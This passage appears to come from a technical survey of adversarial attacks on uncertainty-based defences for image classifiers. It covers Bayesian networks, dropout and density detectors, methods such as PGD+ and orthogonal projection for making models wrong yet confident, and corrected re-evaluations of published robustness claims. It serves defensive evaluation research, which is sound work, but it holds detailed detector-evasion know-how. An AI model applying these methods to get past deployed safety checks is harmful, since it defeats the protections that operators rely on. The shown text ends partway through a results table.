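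Some protection from randomness is real, however. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied what happens when an attacker computes a perturbation δ on one set of sampled networks and the pipeline then draws another set. For a linear classifier, the prediction stays correct exactly when, for every wrong class c that δ moves towards, the length of δ is less than

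(f_y(x) − f_c(x)) / (‖∇ₓ(f_y(x) − f_c(x))‖₂ · cos α)

Here f_y and f_c are the scores of the correct and wrong class under the new draw, and α is the angle between δ and the direction that closes the gap between these scores fastest. An angle of 60° doubles the required length of δ. Averaging over more samples reduces the angle, but the attacker can't bring it to zero without knowing the pipeline's next draw. Results from Athalye's group suggest that at standard budgets the advantage this randomness gives the defender is often too small to save a defence.

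Attacking a more recent defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, required both remedies. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and collects class scores from several layers of a network. It combines them with CrossMax, which rescales the scores and keeps the third-highest for each class. AutoAttack left it with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced these to 11% and 14% on samples of 100 images, with ε = 8/255.

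The CIFAR-10 figure came down in stages. PGD with 500 steps gave 54%. The group then built a copy of the model with a simple mean in place of CrossMax, attacked the copy, and passed the results to the real defence, which gave 33%. Averaging over the randomness gave 28%, and more steps, more draws and a different loss did the rest. Replacing CrossMax in this way affects both passes, which had worked badly in the 2018 study, so neither variant is safe to skip. (The first version of the attack had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the budget. One of the defence's designers found it, and these are the corrected figures.)

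### The loss of the average and the average loss

The EOT formula averages a network's outputs. A classification attack also has to apply a loss to them, and the order matters. Suppose a pipeline averages two sampled networks, and class 1 is correct:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Network B | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 4.61 |
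| Average prediction | 0.455 | 0.425 | 0.12 | 0.79 |

The loss of the average prediction is −ln 0.455 = 0.79. The average of the two losses is 2.36. An attacker who watches the second number would think the attack was going well, but the pipeline still returns class 1. (With only two classes it would not, since the wrong class would then average 0.545.)

The average of the networks' losses is never smaller than the loss of their average prediction, because −log is convex. The average loss can grow without limit even when only one network is fooled. Däubener and Fischer point out that averaging the losses and averaging the predictions give the same gradient when the loss is linear, but generally not for cross-entropy.

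The gradients show why this weakens an attack. Write pₘ for the probability that network m gives the correct class, with M networks in all. Then

gradient of the loss of the average = −(Σₘ ∇pₘ) / (Σₘ pₘ)

gradient of the average loss = −(1/M) Σₘ (∇pₘ / pₘ)

The second formula divides each network's contribution by its own pₘ, so it gives more weight to networks that are already wrong. For the two networks above, the derivative of the average loss with respect to the correct class's logit is about ten times larger for B than for A. For the loss of the average, it is about nine times larger for A, the network that still has to be fooled. The two gradients agree where all the networks give the correct class the same probability, so the mistake may not show at the clean image and may matter only as the attack moves away from it.

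Feng and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the loss of the average, at least when the loss is convex. The gradient of that loss is a ratio of two averages over the posterior, and estimating both from a limited number of samples gives a biased answer. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, remove the bias by combining estimates from randomly chosen sample sizes, weighted so that on average they equal the result for infinitely many samples. Robustness tests may not usually need this correction. Feng's group used the plain estimate with ten networks per step and saw no need for anything more elaborate.

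### The double softmax

A Bayesian pipeline averages probabilities, so it applies softmax before producing an output. Standard attack software is designed for logits, and its cross-entropy function applies softmax itself. An evaluator who connects the two without changes applies softmax twice.

The second softmax treats probabilities between 0 and 1 as if they were logits. Suppose there are ten classes and the model is completely certain, with a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the other nine. The second softmax turns that 1 into

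e / (e + 9) ≈ 0.23

and each 0 into about 0.09. No output can ever look more confident than this. The loss, which should run from zero to infinity, now lies between 1.46 and 2.46 whatever the model does. If the average prediction is nearly certain of one wrong class, halving the correct class's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 should add 0.69 to the loss, but it adds only about 0.01.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking every part of it equally would be harmless. But a second softmax also changes the balance between the parts and brings small gradients closer to being rounded to zero. The fix is to take the logarithm of the averaged probability directly, after adding a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

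### Re-examining the Bayesian robustness claims

Feng's group re-examined the claims that Bayesian neural networks inherently resist attacks. They checked the public code behind the claims that nobody had yet refuted and found errors in all of it.

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) supports the best-known claim with a theorem. It proves that for very large networks trained on unlimited data, the loss gradient averages to zero over the posterior. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, called the data manifold, like a sheet of paper in a room. All such networks agree on the manifold, so the loss can slope only in directions that leave it. For each network with a certain slope, the posterior contains an equally probable one with the opposite slope, so the slopes cancel when averaged.

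Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, later gave a fuller proof for infinitely wide networks and a flat data manifold. They caution that it assumes the exact posterior and guarantees protection only against gradient-based attacks. These limits matter because a zero gradient at the clean image doesn't rule out a wrong prediction a distance ε away. Feng's group doubts that the theory explains the experimental results, though it doesn't dispute the theory itself.

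In those experiments, Carbone and colleagues attacked networks trained on MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Feng's group found three faults in the code:

- It averaged the gradients of separate losses instead of taking the gradient of the loss of the average.
- The networks' logits were so large that many gradients came out as zero.
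- It applied softmax twice.

The group corrected the loss, divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, and then tested the resulting images on the original networks.

| Training | Attack | Reported accuracy | Re-evaluated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
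| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The original experiments used ε = 0.1, but the re-evaluation used the standard MNIST budget of 0.3. Some of the drop must come from the larger budget, though the table can't show how much. The results still show that these networks have almost no robustness at 0.3.

At ε = 0.1, Carbone's group also shifted every pixel up or down by ε at random. This noise reduced the accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network on MNIST to 85.0%, while PGD left it at 97.0%. Noise lowered accuracy more than either gradient attack did in three of their four comparisons. They took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished, as the theorem predicts, but it also shows that PGD was already missing adversarial examples that random noise could find.

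Bortolussi and colleagues reported lower accuracy at the same budget for a different MNIST network: 86.4% under PGD with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% with variational inference, and 33.4% with ordinary training. The Bayesian networks scored higher than the ordinary one, but Feng's group found the same faults in this work. When the group tested its own networks at smaller budgets, accuracy varied a lot with the training settings, and Bayesian networks did not do markedly better than ordinary ones.

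A 2021 defence by Jiaru Zhang and others added a term to Bayesian training that was meant to improve robustness. Its evaluation computed each gradient on one randomly drawn network, so it attacked individual networks rather than the averaged prediction. It also used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, although the whole perturbation budget was below 1. Steps that large move nearly every pixel to one end of its allowed range each time, so the attack can't make small corrections. At ε = 0.16, fixing the evaluation lowered accuracy under PGD from 11.38% to 4.22%.

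Smith and Gal (2018) instead claimed that model uncertainty could help detect adversarial examples. They used Monte Carlo dropout to compare clean, adversarial and noisy photographs of cats and dogs. Their attack also mistakenly applied softmax twice, which caps the top probability at 0.73 when there are two classes. The other errors were in how they tested the detector.

The network contained batch-normalization layers, which rescale values inside the network. In training mode, these layers use the average and spread of the current batch of images, and the code left them in that mode during testing. The code also processed clean, adversarial and noisy images in separate batches, so the detector could tell them apart using batch statistics instead of the individual image.

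The noisy images also had pixel values from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This erased most of the content and made the images nearly alike, so the network's predictions for them had very low uncertainty. The detector accepted these images and rejected both the clean and the adversarial ones, which inflated the overall detection scores.

With the errors fixed, the detector did no better than chance, and model uncertainty worked no better than total uncertainty. A 40-step PGD attack that targeted only accuracy made the detector reject more clean images than adversarial ones. Feng's group then broke the detector more thoroughly with a version of their two-stage attack, which also targets the uncertainty estimate.

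## Ways to make a model wrong and confident at once

A joint attack must make the pipeline return a wrong class t, chosen by the attacker, and also accept the image. The attacker therefore needs a single image x′ within the perturbation budget that satisfies both ŷ(x′) = t and s(x′) ≤ τ.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) explains why this is harder than it looks. An ordinary attack also has two requirements, a wrong label and a small change to the image, but the second is easy to enforce. PGD clips each pixel back into range, so it can use every step to change the label. The threshold on s can't be enforced this way, because finding the nearest image that satisfies it is itself a hard search problem.

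The table lists the main ways around this. Here ℓ is a loss that is small when the classifier returns t, Zⱼ are the logits of the real classes, and wₖ is the k-th sampled network.

| Method | What the attacker minimizes | What the attacker has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "detected" class | ℓ for a classifier with one more logit, (1 + s(x′) − τ) · maxⱼ Zⱼ(x′) | The weight of ℓ against the size of the change |
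| Weighted sum | ℓ(x′) + λ · s(x′) | λ |
| Limit on uncertainty | The size of the change, with confidence in t above 0.95 and s(x′) ≤ s(x) | The required confidence |
| Agreement | Σₖ ℓ(x′; wₖ) | The number of networks, and how confident each should be |
| Taking turns | ℓ(x′) until the label is t, then s(x′) | Only the usual step size |
| Gradient projection | The same, with each step adjusted to leave the other goal alone | Only the usual step size |

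### One weight for two goals

The weighted sum is the obvious choice, and a small example shows how it can fail. Take two networks again, and a picture of a dog that the attacker wants labelled "cat". This pipeline rejects an image if the variance of the two cat probabilities exceeds 0.02. With p̄ for the average cat probability, the attacker minimizes −ln p̄ + λ · variance. Here are four images the search might visit:

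| Image | Network A | Network B | −ln p̄ | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | accepted, correct |
| Halfway | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.152 | rejected |
| Edge of the budget, first | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.048 | rejected |
| Edge of the budget, second | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0 | accepted, wrong |

The attacker wants the last image. If λ is below about 0.54, the third image has a lower total than the last, so minimizing the total favors an image that the pipeline rejects. If λ is above about 21, the halfway image has a higher total than the clean one. An attack that passes through the halfway image would then have to raise the total first, and it may never leave the clean image.

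The trouble at the upper end arises because the variance is zero both when the two networks are right and when they are equally wrong, and higher in between. Ledda and colleagues describe the same pattern in attacks that push the average prediction towards a wrong class. The variance grows until the label flips, then falls once the wrong class has pulled ahead of the others.

In this example any λ between 0.54 and 21 would work, but the range differs from image to image and the attacker doesn't know it beforehand. Bryniarski and colleagues add that λ has to work at both the start and the end of the search, and in the worst case no single value does. They call the typical failure "perturbation waste", in which the attack uses up its budget satisfying one condition by a wide margin and never meets the other.

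### A limit in place of a weight

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, avoided λ by turning the uncertainty into a hard limit. They looked for the smallest change δ that solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂, with confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

The models had two classes, and "confidence" here means confidence in the wrong one. The limit compares the altered image with the clean one, so if the pipeline accepts the clean image, it will accept the altered one too. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the threshold τ. The limit is stricter than necessary when the clean image lies far below the threshold.

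Standard optimizers can handle such limits if confidence and uncertainty change smoothly with the input. A Bayesian neural network's uncertainty does not, so Grosse's group attacked a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model that puts a probability distribution over functions and has a much smoother output. They then tried the resulting adversarial inputs on Bayesian neural networks. They used small tasks, such as filtering spam and telling apart two digits or two kinds of clothing, and trained the Gaussian process on 750 examples.

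Every attack on the Gaussian process changed the label, though the confidence often fell just short of the goal, at about 0.948. Keeping the uncertainty low required almost no extra change to the image. For the digits 3 and 8, the average change per pixel was 0.030 with the limit on uncertainty and 0.029 without it, and for 1 and 9 it was 0.053 either way. Some attacks made much larger changes, because the method minimizes the change but doesn't cap it. Getting trousers classified as ankle boots, or the reverse, took an average change of 0.194 per pixel.

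Many of these examples also fooled the Bayesian neural networks, which gave wrong answers with high confidence and low variance. When examples from an ordinary attack on a non-Bayesian network fooled the Bayesian networks, the variance was generally high, as a defender would hope. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. Results from two-class tasks of this size can't establish that in general, but a defender who had tried only the ordinary attack would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

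### The dropout detector

Carlini and Wagner had met the problem a year earlier, in a detector proposed by Feinman and others. It keeps dropout switched on and runs each image through the network L times. With Fᵣ(x) for the probabilities from run r, the uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/L) Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σᵣ Fᵣ(x)‖²

This is the variance of each class's probability across the runs, summed over the classes. The detector flags an image as adversarial when U(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Carlini and Wagner found that any number of runs above 20 gave much the same result, and used 30.

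The detector did well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. With τ = 0.02, it caught 96% of the MNIST examples made with the early attacks FGSM and JSMA, and flagged fewer than 1% of clean images. (Ledda and colleagues' summary of this work gives the 96% as a CIFAR-10 figure.) Against Carlini and Wagner's own, stronger attack, it caught 75% of examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

The first joint attack reused the extra-class method that had beaten an earlier detector, replacing that detector's score with U(x) − τ. The combined function would have worked with a perfect optimizer, but in practice the uncertainty detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

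Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a difference in scale. Their attack uses a single constant, c, to weigh the loss against the size of the change. This suits logits because their scale stays fairly steady, but U is computed from probabilities, whose gradients vary by several orders of magnitude.

When a network gives a class the probability p, a small rise in that class's logit raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. At p = 0.5 the factor is 0.25. If one sampled network gives the target a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.001, they disagree almost as much as possible, but the factor for each is only about 0.001. The gradient of U therefore nearly vanishes just when the attacker needs it.

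Their second attack left U out altogether. They sampled K networks, each with its own fixed dropout pattern, and added up a margin loss for each:

ℓ′(x′) = Σₖ max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zₖ(x′)ᵢ − Zₖ(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Each network's term in the sum is based on the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. A network that still prefers another class adds a positive amount. Once the target leads by κ, that network's loss stays constant and the attack concentrates on the other networks.

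The reasoning is that if enough sampled networks all return t, a new one probably will too, and the detector will then measure little variance. U also depends on how confident the networks are. If every run gives t a probability of at least 0.9, U stays below 0.01, half the threshold. But with two classes and two runs, one giving t 0.99 and the other 0.51, U is 0.12 even though both runs return t. A larger κ helps keep U low because it requires more confidence from each network.

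This attack fooled the classifier and the detector 98% of the time. On MNIST, the average L2 change rose from 2.05 for an unprotected network to 3.68, which was almost noticeable. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which was still invisible.

The detector therefore made attacks harder, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they tested that they had not completely broken. They think this is because the attacker never sees the dropout patterns that the detector will draw. Finding an example that works for unseen patterns is almost as hard as finding one that works on a network the attacker can't access. When they trained two MNIST networks on different data and attacked one, 90% of the examples also fooled the other. Raising the average change to the images to 4.23 increased that share to 98%.

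### When averaging the losses helps

Adding up losses over sampled networks seems to contradict what Feng's group recommended for Bayesian pipelines, which was to average the predictions first and then take the loss. The two recommendations fit together once the direction of the search is clear. Let pₘ be the probability that network m gives some class, p̄ the ordinary average of these probabilities, and g their geometric mean. Then

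(1/M) Σₘ (−ln pₘ) = −ln p̄ + ln(p̄ / g)

The left side is the average loss. The first term on the right is the loss of the average prediction. The second term is never negative and is zero only when every network gives the class the same probability, so it measures disagreement. The average loss already contains an uncertainty term.

An untargeted attack maximizes the loss on the correct class. If that loss is averaged over the networks, the attack is rewarded for making them disagree, which was one of the errors in the Bayesian evaluations. A targeted attack minimizes the loss on a wrong class, so averaging the loss penalizes disagreement instead. This helps an attacker who must keep the variance below a threshold.

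Suppose three sampled networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.001. The mean is 0.65, so a pipeline that acts on the mean prediction already returns the wrong label, but the variance is 0.21, and a detector like Feinman's would flag the image. The loss of the mean prediction pushes each of the first two networks' cat logits about 20 times harder than the third's, because the third is so confident in "dog" that its cat probability barely responds. The average of the three networks' separate losses pushes the third's cat logit about 50 times harder than either of the others.

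The choice then depends on how the pipeline uses its networks. Against a threshold on variance or mutual information, the attacker should sum or average the targeted losses, so that the attack focuses on the networks that haven't yet moved toward the target. If the pipeline takes both its label and its entropy from the mean prediction, the loss of the average fits better, since it doesn't use up the perturbation budget on a network that is hard to fool and isn't needed to shift the mean. The two losses converge as the attack nears complete success, because three networks can average 0.99 on the target label only if each gives it at least 0.97. Ledda and colleagues present Carlini and Wagner's method as a cross-entropy loss on the average prediction. That attack is workable, but the original method added up the losses of separate networks.

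### Working in phases

Feinman's group proposed a second detector, which checks whether an image resembles the training data. Let h(x) be the output of the network's last hidden layer, and let Xₜ be the training images of the class t that the network predicts. The detector computes a kernel density,

KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σᵥ exp(−‖h(x) − h(v)‖² / σ²)

where v runs over Xₜ and σ sets how quickly the resemblance fades with distance. A low density means that the image is unlike others with its label, and the detector flags it.

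On CIFAR-10 this failed without any adaptive attack. In 80% of cases the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image. On MNIST the detector did stop the ordinary attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a second loss:

ℓ₂(x′) = max(−ln KDE(x′) − m, 0)

Here m is the median of −ln KDE over the training images. The loss falls to zero once the altered image's estimated density is at least as high as that of half the training images, so it doesn't push the density any higher.

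They ran the attack in two phases. The first ignored the detector and produced an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually flagged. The second started from that example and minimized the size of the change together with both losses. With two phases, they could choose one constant c for getting the wrong label and another for getting past the detector.

The attack worked with an average change of 3.81, at which people begin to notice something odd. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which was already known to resist attacks on MNIST. Keeping the detector's details secret helps little, since an attacker who estimated the density from a separate 5% of the training data succeeded with the same amount of change.

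Bryniarski and colleagues turned the two phases into a general rule. At each step the attack looks at the current label. If it isn't t, the step reduces ℓ. If it is t, the step reduces the detector's score. The attack can switch back whenever it loses the label, and it never spends a step on the label when it already has it. Applied to a variance threshold, this also gets the search past the hump, because the variance plays no part until the label has flipped. (Feng's group also split the work in two for PGD+, its attack on Bayesian neural networks.)

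Taking turns can still go wrong when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, since each step then undoes the previous one. Gradient projection is meant to prevent this. Let a be the gradient of the loss the attacker wants to reduce now, and b the gradient of the other one. Instead of moving against a, the attack moves against

a − ((a · b) / (b · b)) b

which is at right angles to b. Take an image with two pixels, a = (3, 1) and b = (−2, 2). A small step of size α against a lowers the first loss by 10α but raises the second by 4α. The projected direction is (2, 2). A step against it lowers the first loss by 8α and, to a first approximation, leaves the second where it was. (Keeping only the signs of the result, as PGD does for an L∞ budget, generally spoils the right angle.)

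The projected direction is the gradient of a weighted sum, with λ recomputed at every step. In the example, λ is 0.5. If the two gradients point in similar directions, λ is negative, and the attack loses progress it could have made on both goals.

Bryniarski's group tested both methods on four published detectors. The figures below are success rates at ε = 0.01, with each detector's threshold set to flag 5% of clean images. The attacker had to make the model predict a randomly chosen class.

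| Detector | What it looks for | Original evaluation | Taking turns | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Traces of patterns that its designers planted in training | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Unusual activity inside the network | At most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Differences from a second network that sees a transformed image | At most 9% | 91% | 93% |
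| Steganalysis | Disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | Not run | 99% |

Every attack they ran at ε = 0.031 succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The steganalysis result is weaker evidence than the others, because the group replaced the detector's final classifier with a small neural network of its own. Against Dense Layer Analysis, projection did much worse than alternating, possibly because the gradients often pointed in similar directions. None of these detectors uses an uncertainty estimate, but the method needs only a score with a usable gradient, so entropy or variance could replace the detector's score. The group advises against applying the attack blindly to new defences.

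### Joint attacks on recent detectors

An attack on accuracy alone can make some models both wrong and confident. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three attacks on CLIP and found that each lowered both its accuracy and its entropy on most of the 16 datasets. A detector that flags high entropy would have missed many of those errors, so it makes sense to run an accuracy-only attack first and measure its effect on uncertainty.

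Variance detectors have also changed since Feinman's. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, choose the sampling probabilities separately for each image so as to make its variance as small as possible. They then flag the image if even this minimum is above the threshold. The idea is that clean images will benefit more than adversarial ones, which reduces false alarms. It also gives an attacker a shortcut, at least in principle. An image that gets a low variance under any one setting of the probabilities must have a low minimum too. (In practice the method minimizes layer by layer, so it may miss that setting.)

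Recent evaluations often use standard attacks. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) measures rejection under FGSM and PGD, and *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) evaluates selective classification under 20-step PGD. These attacks normally target only the label, so good results against them don't show how well a pipeline would withstand a joint attack on accuracy and uncertainty.

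Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran joint attacks on their detector, *USAD*, which judges a batch of images at a time. It compares the batch with a set of clean images by how widely the network's internal features are spread and how those features vary when random noise is added to each image. To set a threshold, it shuffles the two groups together many times and records how large a difference arises by chance. A clean batch then triggers an alarm no more than about 5% of the time.

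Their first joint attack was a version of PGD that maximizes the classification loss minus the detector's statistic. The table gives the share of fully adversarial CIFAR-10 batches that each detector flagged at ε = 4/255.

| Detector | 10 images, ordinary PGD | 10 images, joint | 50 images, ordinary PGD | 50 images, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread only | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
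| Response to noise only | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| USAD (both) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

The apparently strong result in the last row came from a weak attack, which took only five steps and had no weight in its objective to balance the two parts. The spread statistic cannot exceed 1, while the classification loss has no upper limit and the attack sums it over all the images. USAD's combined statistic is on yet another scale. A similar mismatch had already caused Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the dropout detector to fail.

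A second test ran a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack for 200 steps, with a separate loss for evading the detector. USAD flagged 44.8% of batches of 50, and PFD, a detector that judges images one by one, flagged none of the images. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that USAD is much more robust than PFD. That is true in this test, but more than half of the batches got through even though every image in them was adversarial. The extra steps may not be the only reason, because this attack also minimized the L2 change and had no fixed L∞ budget.

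An attacker can also make detection harder by mixing adversarial images with clean ones in the same batch. Against ordinary PGD at ε = 8/255, USAD flagged 65% of batches of 50 when a tenth of the images were adversarial. When only one image in 50 was adversarial, it flagged 5% of batches, about its false-alarm rate on clean batches.

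## A two-stage attack on Bayesian neural networks

A joint attack on a Bayesian neural network has to make the average prediction of many sampled networks wrong while keeping the entropy of that average low. Feng and colleagues' attack, PGD+, runs two PGD attacks in a row, the first on the label and the second on the uncertainty estimate. It has no weight to tune for balancing the two goals. They used it to test whether Bayesian neural networks trained in four ways can reject adversarial examples.

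### Eighty steps

The attacker has white-box access and can draw networks from the model's posterior. Let x₀ be the original image and ŷ the label the model gives it. At each step the attack draws ten networks, and p̄ is their average prediction. For the first 40 steps, PGD+ raises the loss on ŷ:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ[−log p̄_ŷ(xₜ)]))

For the next 40 steps it continues from x₄₀ and lowers the entropy of the average prediction:

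xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ H(p̄(xₜ))))

In both stages, the projection Π keeps the image within ε of x₀. If the second stage projected around x₄₀ instead, the total change could reach 2ε.

The pipeline averages 100 networks to make each prediction. The second stage targets total uncertainty because Feng's group found no advantage in rejecting inputs by model uncertainty alone.

PGD+ doesn't need the true label. If the model classifies the original image correctly, its prediction ŷ is the true label. If it doesn't, the first stage pushes the image away from a wrong label and may lead the model to classify it correctly.

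### Why the wrong label usually survives

Entropy is low whenever the model is confident, whether it is right or wrong. Lowering the entropy could therefore take the image back to the correct class, and the gradient explains why this is unlikely. For a softmax output q with logits z, the derivative of the entropy H is

∂H/∂z_c = −q_c (H + log q_c)

*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives this formula for a different purpose, adapting a model to new data. A small step that lowers the entropy raises the logit of every class whose probability is above e^(−H) and lowers the rest. The most probable class is never below that level, and its logit rises fastest. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) splits the entropy into two parts and finds that one of them also favours classes that already have high probabilities.

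The three-class example from earlier shows the effect. Class 1 is correct, and the pipeline rejects outputs with an entropy above 0.5.

| Output before the step | Entropy | e^(−H) | Logits that rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.38 | 0.69 | class 1 |
| (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) | 0.85 | 0.43 | class 2 |
| (0.04, 0.50, 0.46) | 0.83 | 0.43 | class 2, and class 3 more slowly |

The first output is for the clean image, so lowering its entropy would only make the model more confident in the correct answer. The attack therefore has to change the label first. The other two outputs are wrong, but the pipeline rejects them. Lowering their entropy moves the model towards a confident prediction of class 2, which the pipeline would accept.

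Similarly, when predictions are averaged over networks, the step raises the logit of the average's top class in every sampled network, including those that still predict the correct class. The effect is weak in a network that assigns almost all its probability to another class.

None of this guarantees that the label stays wrong, because changing a pixel affects all the logits at once and the steps have a fixed size. PGD+ also follows a fixed schedule, so if the image slips back into the correct class during the second stage, the remaining steps make the model more confident in the correct answer. The alternating attack from Bryniarski's group would instead go back to making the label wrong.

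The first stage also has to succeed. When Feng's group attacked Smith and Gal's dropout detector, the gradients shrank during an ordinary 40-step PGD attack. The group therefore first attacked the same network with dropout off, then turned dropout back on and ran 40 steps against the uncertainty estimate, starting from the first attack's result. With a budget of 10/255, this two-stage attack cut the model's accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector.

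Reversing the second stage can weaken the attack considerably. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) tested an attack also called PGD+, but its second stage raises the entropy instead of lowering it. An undefended Bayesian network on MNIST kept 6% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 53% under 25 steps of PGD followed by 25 steps of raising entropy. Some of that difference may come from the shorter first stage. But raising the entropy also takes probability away from the leading class, which by then is usually wrong, so it can make the prediction correct again.

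Feng and colleagues chose two stages because PGD+ was stronger in their trials than either 80 steps of PGD on accuracy alone or PGD on a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty. They add that each stage is designed for one of the attack's two goals. Their published tables compare PGD+ only with 40-step PGD, so they don't show how large its advantage over the weighted sum was or how carefully the group tuned the weight.

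### Four kinds of Bayesian network

The group trained Bayesian networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and three approximations that need less computation: Monte Carlo dropout, parameter-space variational inference (PSVI), and function-space variational inference (FSVI). PSVI fits a separate distribution to each weight. FSVI works with the functions that the networks compute rather than with their weights, and Feng and colleagues describe it as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates.

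The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the standard budgets, and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, at ε = 0.1. The results below come from a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and from ResNet-18, a larger network, on CIFAR-10. There are no CIFAR-10 results for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo because ResNet-18 is too large for that method.

Without rejection, all the networks failed under 40-step PGD. The Bayesian networks kept 0.5% to 0.6% accuracy on MNIST, 5.4% to 6.7% on FashionMNIST and 4.2% to 5.3% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks did about the same, with 1.1%, 8.0% and 4.7%. Testing only with the single-step FGSM attack would have made FSVI look much more robust, since it kept 42% accuracy on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10.

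The accuracy left after PGD is close to the share of clean images that the Bayesian networks got wrong, which was 0.6% to 0.8% on MNIST, 7.0% to 7.7% on FashionMNIST and 5.3% to 6.5% on CIFAR-10. One would expect this if the PGD attack also used the model's own prediction as its label, because it would then have pushed some misclassified images onto the correct class. Feng's group says only that it had not optimized the attacks to reach zero accuracy. An evaluator can avoid the problem by counting any image the model already misclassifies as a success for the attacker, since a perturbation of zero is within the budget.

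### Average selective accuracy

To test rejection, the group mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers. At a rejection rate r, the pipeline discards the fraction r of images with the highest entropy and classifies the rest. Selective accuracy is the fraction of those classifications that are correct. Average selective accuracy is its mean over rejection rates from 0% to 99%, or the area under the curve of selective accuracy against rejection rate.

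Its range follows from a simple case. Suppose the model gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, so that accuracy is 50% before it rejects anything. A perfect detector discards attacked images first. For r up to 0.5, the correct answers are still half of the original set, and the accepted images are a share 1 − r of it, so

accuracy = 0.5 / (1 − r)

This rises to 100% at r = 0.5 and stays there. The worst possible detector discards the clean images first, which gives

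accuracy = (0.5 − r) / (1 − r)

This falls to zero at r = 0.5 and stays there. The averages are

best: ½ ln 2 + ½ ≈ 84.7%

worst: ½ − ½ ln 2 ≈ 15.3%

A detector that rejects at random scores 50%.

Feng and colleagues give the range as 12.5% to 87.5% because they treat both curves as straight lines up to r = 0.5. At a rejection rate of 25%, the perfect detector's accuracy is 66.7%, since out of every 100 images it rejects 25 misclassified ones and accepts 50 correctly classified and 25 misclassified ones. A straight line would put it at 75%. The difference is small, but it matters for results near the bottom of the range.

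The curve for the perfect detector follows a known bound, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains. If a model gets a share a of all inputs right and accepts a share c, its best possible selective accuracy is 100% when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses this bound as a benchmark and measures how far real classifiers fall below it.

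Averaging the bound over all rejection rates gives a maximum of a(1 − ln a), which is 84.7% only when a is one half. A weak attack leaves more correct answers, which raises a and therefore the maximum. On MNIST, for example, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network still classified 21% of the FGSM images correctly. In that case a is about 0.60 and the maximum is 91%, so the network's score of 86.67% under FGSM in the table below is possible.

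### How the four methods did

The table gives average selective accuracy in percent for the half-clean, half-attacked mix.

| Dataset | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.67 | 63.16 | 60.16 |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.33 | 24.58 | 27.33 |
| MNIST | PSVI | 74.98 | 35.28 | 20.28 |
| MNIST | FSVI | 88.53 | 38.79 | 17.52 |
| FashionMNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.22 | 47.73 | 41.30 |
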